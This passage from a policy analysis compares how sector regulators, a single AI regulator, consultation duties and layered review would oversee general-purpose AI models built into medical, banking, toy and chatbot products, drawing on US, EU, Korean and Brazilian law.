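| Talking bear, US | CPSC | Nobody, as far as its speech goes | Only the provider | The provider, in Kumma's case | CPSC, for physical injuries | Gap |
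| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nobody, in law | Government testers, by agreement | Commerce, on disputed authority | No one regulator | Gap: no duty to consider the products that used it |

In all the AI cases, only the model's provider can undo the update that caused the harm, not the body that hears about it. Governments have very different powers over the provider. The European Commission can demand the model's weights, whereas the FDA and the CPSC normally deal only with the company that sells the finished product.

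The cases also differ in what triggers oversight. The FDA's trigger is intended use, the CPSC's is a physical cause of injury, and the Commerce Department's in June was hacking. A company can change its product's intended use by rewriting its claims. Bank supervision is based on the bank's licence, so a bank gains little by describing its credit assistant differently.

The same gap exists beyond these cases. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading model developer, including the EU, the UK, South Korea and Brazil. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. None of the instruments made any body responsible for noticing when the same failure appeared in several deployments, which the four products in the running example need.

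### What the FDA's test takes for granted

The FDA chooses a lead centre by asking which part of a product contributes most to its intended effect. This method requires one finished product, one sponsor responsible for it, a stable composition, and centres that report to the same head. A stent easily meets all four conditions.

The triage device is a finished product with a stated use, unlike the model inside it, which has no intended therapeutic effect of its own to compare. The consumer chatbot is an awkward case because the company has finished it but given it no main purpose.

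The stent's maker is responsible to the FDA for the drug coating as well as the scaffold, even if it buys the drug from another company. It can take on that responsibility because the drug's supplier must warn customers before changing what is in its master file. The triage company also appears to be a single sponsor, but it may be unable to examine the model, keep an old version or refuse an update. A lead regulator with authority over only the triage company has the same limits. US law can require two companies behind a combination product to tell each other about injuries, but only if each holds an FDA application, and the model provider holds none.

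The choice of lead regulator depends little on whether the product's composition is stable. The triage device remains a medical product whichever model runs it, so a model update would not move it from the FDA to another regulator. But the update can make the FDA's earlier safety judgment out of date, and choosing a lead regulator does not fix that.

The last condition is missing altogether. The FDA's commissioner can settle disputes between the agency's centres, but the FDA, the OCC and the CPSC have no common superior below the president. Europe manages without a common superior for coated stents only because a law specifies whom the notified body must consult and what happens if the answer is unfavourable.

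### Two different questions about who should lead

A version of the test could still help choose between sector regulators. Suppose the toymaker sells a bear that reminds a child with diabetes to check her blood sugar and tells her what to do about the reading. The bear is both a toy and a medical device, but it is one finished product from one company, and its purpose doesn't change when the model does. Parents buy it mainly for the advice, so the FDA would lead and consult the CPSC about the battery. If neither purpose were clearly the main one, the regulator that already oversees similar products could lead or, if there were none, the regulator that best understands the most serious risks.

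Before comparing purposes, the test would need to establish whether each candidate regulator has legal authority over the main danger. The FDA ignores risk when it compares modes of action, which is tolerable among centres that administer the same statute. But the CPSC says it has no power over what a toy says, so it shouldn't lead on a talking product merely because children mostly play with it.

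The test does not, however, help to choose between a regulator of models and a regulator of products, because either way of applying it gives the same answer for all four products. If the test is which part produces the output, oversight always goes to the model regulator, since the model writes every question the triage device asks and every sentence the bear speaks. If the test is what the product is for, oversight always goes to the sector regulator. The test would also give the problem to one body when the faulty update requires two kinds of knowledge, one to recognise that a missed question about breathing is dangerous and another to find out why the model dropped it.

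The real task is therefore to divide the work on each product, and there are four main designs for doing so.

### Sector regulators alone

In the simplest design, each regulator deals with AI in its own products and nobody regulates the model itself. MedTech Europe wants something close to this for medical devices. Schwab and colleagues interviewed an expert on Chilean regulation who made a more general case for it. The expert argued that authorities that know their field can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, although rules made this way have less democratic backing.

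Brazil now works this way, though not by design. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the country still had no general AI law in August 2026, and individual regulators were writing their own rules. The telecommunications regulator required operators that use AI to follow eight principles, including fairness and transparency. In February, the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution, due to take effect on August 26, that bars AI systems from giving diagnoses, prognoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. By August, the general AI bill had been with the Chamber of Deputies for about 20 months.

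The medical resolution is quick and specific. A Brazilian hospital could use the triage device to rank patients, as long as the device did not tell patients their diagnosis. But the council probably has no authority over a technology company that runs a general chatbot and employs no doctors, and people would still ask the chatbot about symptoms such as chest pain.

Schwab and colleagues found the same limit in rules written for individual sectors. Of the 97 provisions on general-purpose AI they counted, only four (three from Singapore and one from Britain) treated the model itself as the thing to evaluate, and none of the four was enforceable. Rules for the regulated firm had more force. Firms often follow financial guidance even when it isn't law, apparently because they expect their supervisor to raise the matter if they don't. Medical and toy regulators have no such ongoing relationship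 with a model provider.

The main objection to this design is that no sector regulator can make the provider do anything. Each regulator also needs staff who can test a language model, and such people are scarce.

Regulated customers can put pressure on suppliers through contracts, as British financial firms have done with computing companies. This works where a sector buys enough to matter to the supplier. Banks do, but a company the size of FoloToy has little bargaining power, and its supplier could drop it in a day.

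### One AI regulator

A government could instead put models and the products that contain them under a single authority. Calls in Washington for an "FDA for AI" cover only part of this approach, since they mostly concern the release of models. A bill in Kenya would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers.

Few such bodies exist. Of the 31 institutions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that governments had created specially for AI, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those, the Kenyan office, is still only a proposal. Two more are in the United Arab Emirates, where the researchers found no binding federal rules on general-purpose AI for them to enforce. The fourth is the EU's AI Office, which acts as a single AI regulator when one company makes both a model and a general chatbot.

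South Korea offers a fuller, though imperfect, national example. Its AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026, and gives the Minister of Science and ICT authority over both model developers and the companies that sell products using their models. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), if an investigation finds a violation, the minister can order either the developer or the seller to stop or correct it. The minister can also halt a "high-impact" product until its maker has the required safeguards.

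High-impact AI means AI in certain listed fields that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The list in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* includes medical devices and loan assessments, so the triage device and the credit assistant could both qualify. Toys are not on the list, so the bear's maker would mainly have to tell buyers that the toy uses generative AI.

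DLA Piper expects the privacy, communications and competition agencies to keep handling matters in their own fields, so it does not regard the ministry as a single supervisory authority. Sector laws also still apply, which means a medical device could be subject to two sets of similar duties.

In November 2025, the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT proposed that a company which takes "identical or similar measures" under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, should count as having met the AI law's duties for high-impact products. The September version had also recognised equivalent measures, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025). The final decree took effect with the Act, and the government amended it in July 2026.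 It is unclear whether the clause survived unchanged. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the decree in force, sets out the duties for high-impact AI without mentioning the clause.

The proposal would spare the triage company much repetition, but its effect depends on how the ministry interprets "similar". A device law can require thorough risk management without covering how the provider tests its updates. If the ministry accepted such a law as equivalent, it would leave open a gap that the AI law might have closed. The EU's condition is stricter, because an AI Act requirement can be limited only if protection is equal or better.

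Korea also illustrates the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. A single regulator gives companies one place to apply pressure, and the risk grows when that regulator must also promote the industry, as Korea's ministry must. The ministry described its approach to the decree as "promoting rather than regulating". According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, it is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

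*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) concluded from the September draft that the law was largely an empty shell, and expected meaningful oversight of AI to come from data protection law. That may be too harsh, since a government can have good reasons to introduce a new law gently. But a provider worth billions would hardly notice the fine, so the minister's power to stop a product matters far more.

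Defenders of a single regulator can reply that companies capture sector regulators too, and that the press and the courts can watch one body more easily than ten. A government can also give the job of promotion to another body. Defenders also have a good answer on scarce expertise, at least for the model, because the experts could all work in one place.

The case for a single regulator is much weaker for the products, because it would also have to judge emergency medicine, lending and child development. It could hire its own medical reviewers, but it would be cheaper to ask the ones who already work for the medical regulator.

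### A lead regulator that must consult

Under this design, the sector regulator leads oversight of the product but must by law consult a body with expertise in AI models. Europe already regulates drug-coated stents this way, and the medicines authority consulted there can veto approval, a power the FDA's consulted centres lack.

Brazil's government has proposed a looser arrangement, in which its data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the other regulators. The Senate unanimously approved a general AI bill on December 10, 2024. But only the executive can propose new administrative structures, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains, so in December 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill that would set up a National Artificial Intelligence System with the ANPD at its centre. Baumert (2025), in *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*, thought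 Brazil then had a clear roadmap.

The coordinating system is still a proposal. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on the general bill on May 27, 2026, but political disagreements and the election calendar delayed the vote. In August, TozziniFreire reported that there was no new date. If the deputies make significant changes, the Senate will have to vote again.

Having a coordinator does not give each product a lead regulator, and coordinating is weaker than a duty to consult. But under the 2024 draft described in DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024), the ANPD was also meant to reduce the "regulatory asymmetry" in sectors that have no regulator, which the FDA's arrangement does not do. Someone would then have to oversee what the talking bear says. The ANPD has begun to gain some practical experience through a supervised trial programme with three companies, one of which makes a medical assistant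 based on customised language models.

The obvious objection is delay. The FDA's device centre missed most of the due dates in Eastern Research Group's sample. A European medicines authority can take much longer to advise on the drug in a stent than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before retiring a model. Advice that slow could arrive months after the model was retired.

Advice arrives late partly because regulators have little incentive to give it on time. When an FDA designation is late, the company's own choice of centre stands, but a late consultation has no comparable consequence. A law could let the lead regulator proceed if no advice arrived by a fixed date. This would limit delays, but the lead would lose the advice that takes longest to prepare, which would probably be about the newest and least familiar models. In an emergency, the lead should restrict the product at once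 and consult afterwards.

The advising body could also save time by writing one opinion on each model version and sending it to every regulator that asks.

### Layered review

Under layered review, a model-level regulator examines a model once, and each sector regulator uses the findings when it reviews a product. The sector regulator tests only what depends on the product, such as how a triage device performs with frightened patients in a noisy waiting room. When the provider changes the model, the model-level regulator updates its findings and tells the sector regulators, which decide what needs retesting.

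The FDA's proposed model files would do some of this within medicine. McDermid and colleagues do not propose a particular set of regulators, but they want people to be able to trace safety evidence from a general-purpose model to its uses, partly to make clear who is responsible for what.

No government uses the whole design. The EU has both layers, but little information passes between them unless a device authority requests it under Article 75.

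Korea has a rule on reusing evidence, but the evidence passes between companies, and no regulator has to examine it first. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that if the developer has already taken the required measures on risk management, explanation or user protection, and the integrator has not materially changed the system, the integrator can adopt those measures and count as compliant. Eichen thinks the integrator must still build them into its own procedures and add whatever its setting requires. The integrator is also still responsible for human oversight and documentation.

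Min objected to the September version of this rule because it seemed to release most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility. Eichen reads the later guidance as leaving the integrator with more responsibility than Min feared.

But the rule may not help the triage company. An integrator that fundamentally changes what it receives becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties. According to Eichen, the ministry's guidance gives building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as an example of such a change. The triage company does that, so it presumably could not rely on the provider's measures. The guidance isn't binding, but if the ministry follows it, companies building high-impact products will be the least able to use shared evidence, even though it would save them the most work.

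A more basic objection is that evidence about a model may show little about how a product performs in use. Car engineers have had the same problem with ordinary parts. The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 allows a company to analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor on which one of them had advised. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one real design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor has arrangements, since its customers can keep thinking of new ones.

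The best reply is that a model review can record faults without declaring the model safe. If reviewers report that a version tends to lose standing instructions in long conversations, the medical and toy regulators both know to test long conversations, even though neither yet knows how much harm the fault would cause. Evidence of a fault carries over to products much better than evidence of quality. Xu and Wu found that a high average score can hide faults.

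This reply holds only if nobody treats the findings as a certificate. A bank that skipped its own tests because a regulator had already looked at the model would be worse off than before. The model-level regulator also needs authority to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without that authority, and CAISI in the United States lacks it too.

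### The faulty update under each design

The provider now releases the update that makes its model worse at following standing instructions, and all four products go wrong.

| Design | Who learns first | Who can order a fix for all four products | What regulators review twice | Who gains by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | Each regulator, about its own product | Nobody | The same model, once in each sector | A triage company that sells a "health companion" |
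| One AI regulator | The AI regulator, if reports go to it | The AI regulator, if the law covers ordinary faults | Products that also keep a sector regulator | A company that argues its way off the list of serious uses |
| Lead regulator that must consult | The lead regulator, then its adviser | Nobody, unless the adviser has power over the provider | The same model, each time a lead asks | A company whose new label moves it to a weaker lead, or to none |
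| Layered review | The model-level regulator, if its tests catch the fault; otherwise the sectors | The model-level regulator, if the law covers ordinary faults | Little, if the sectors accept its findings | A provider just below the threshold for review |

Under any of the designs, a hospital may well be the first to notice a problem. The designs differ in where its report goes and whether anyone compares it with reports about the other three products. With sector regulators alone, nobody would, unless officials happened to talk to each other. With compulsory consultation, the medical and bank regulators would put similar questions to the same adviser, which could spot the pattern. That pattern would not include the bear if the toy regulator thought speech was outside its remit and so never consulted the adviser.

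A single AI regulator doesn't automatically learn of problems sooner. Eichen reports that Korean guidance tells developers of the largest models to notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning about a safety incident. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents, though a draft notice that might create one was out for consultation in mid-2026. Both can be right if the 24-hour rule rests on guidance alone. In either case, the duty falls on the developer, which probably doesn't know about the breathing question. Korea's financial supervisor has separate, voluntary guidance under which a bank would report a serious AI incident to it, so even in Korea the loan errors and the triage errors would go to different offices at first.

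All four designs could borrow from finance, where rules on operational resilience already require some firms to group incidents and look for a common cause. Schwab and colleagues found nothing equivalent in any of the AI instruments they studied. For embedded models, a similar rule could start by adding a field for the model's name and version to every incident form. An official who sorted the reports by that field would see that four unrelated products had failed in the same week on the same version. But the integrator would need to know which version it was running, and it may not know if the provider changed the model without changing its name.

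Only layered review offers a real chance of finding the fault before any product fails, but the model-level regulator would have to see the update in advance and test for this kind of fault. Finding a rare fault can take hundreds of long conversations, and a regulator that tested mainly for hacking or weapons would not run them.

Ordering a fix is harder than it looks in the table. In Korea, as in the EU, an update could make a model somewhat worse at following instructions without breaking any rule the authorities could enforce. A regulator with authority over the provider can therefore do little unless the law also contains a duty that the bad update breaches.

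Such a duty could be narrow. The law might require a provider to keep the previous version available until its customers in regulated sectors have had a fixed time to test the new one. A regulator could enforce that without first proving that the update was dangerous, since proving it might take months. The triage company would switch back on the first day, and the toymaker could too if the provider kept the old version open to everyone. The provider would pay to run two versions and would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

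Duplication takes a different form in each design. Sector regulators working alone might each ask for the same basic tests of the same model. A single AI regulator would repeat the work of any sector regulator that kept its powers, which is the problem the Korean equivalence clause was meant to solve. Layered review avoids most duplication in theory, but in practice only if sector regulators trust findings they did not produce.

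A company can benefit from relabelling its product wherever a regulator's authority depends on how the company describes it. This could happen in Korea even with one ministry in charge. Eichen explains that under the guidance, AI generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision, although that factor doesn't apply in every sector. The maker of the credit assistant could sell it as a drafting aid and leave the bank to provide the reviewer. If the loan officer approves whatever the assistant drafts, the product should count as high-impact, but the companies assess this themselves before launch. They can ask the ministry to confirm their assessment, which would generally take 30 days under the draft decree. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, had serious concerns about how the draft would distinguish high-impact products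 from others.

A medical product might gain even more by staying outside the Digital Medical Products Act. Korea's guidance ties a medical device's high-impact status to its classification under that Act, so a "health companion" outside it might avoid the heavier duties of both laws, unless the ministry treated it as high-impact under the broader heading of healthcare.

Under layered review, the "health companion" would still avoid clinical testing, but the model inside it would be examined, so changing the label would avoid less scrutiny. The incentive to avoid review would shift to the model's provider, which could stop training just short of a threshold. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations, while Korea's safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but below the Korean one. A model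 just short of either threshold could still run the triage device, the credit assistant, the bear and the chatbot.
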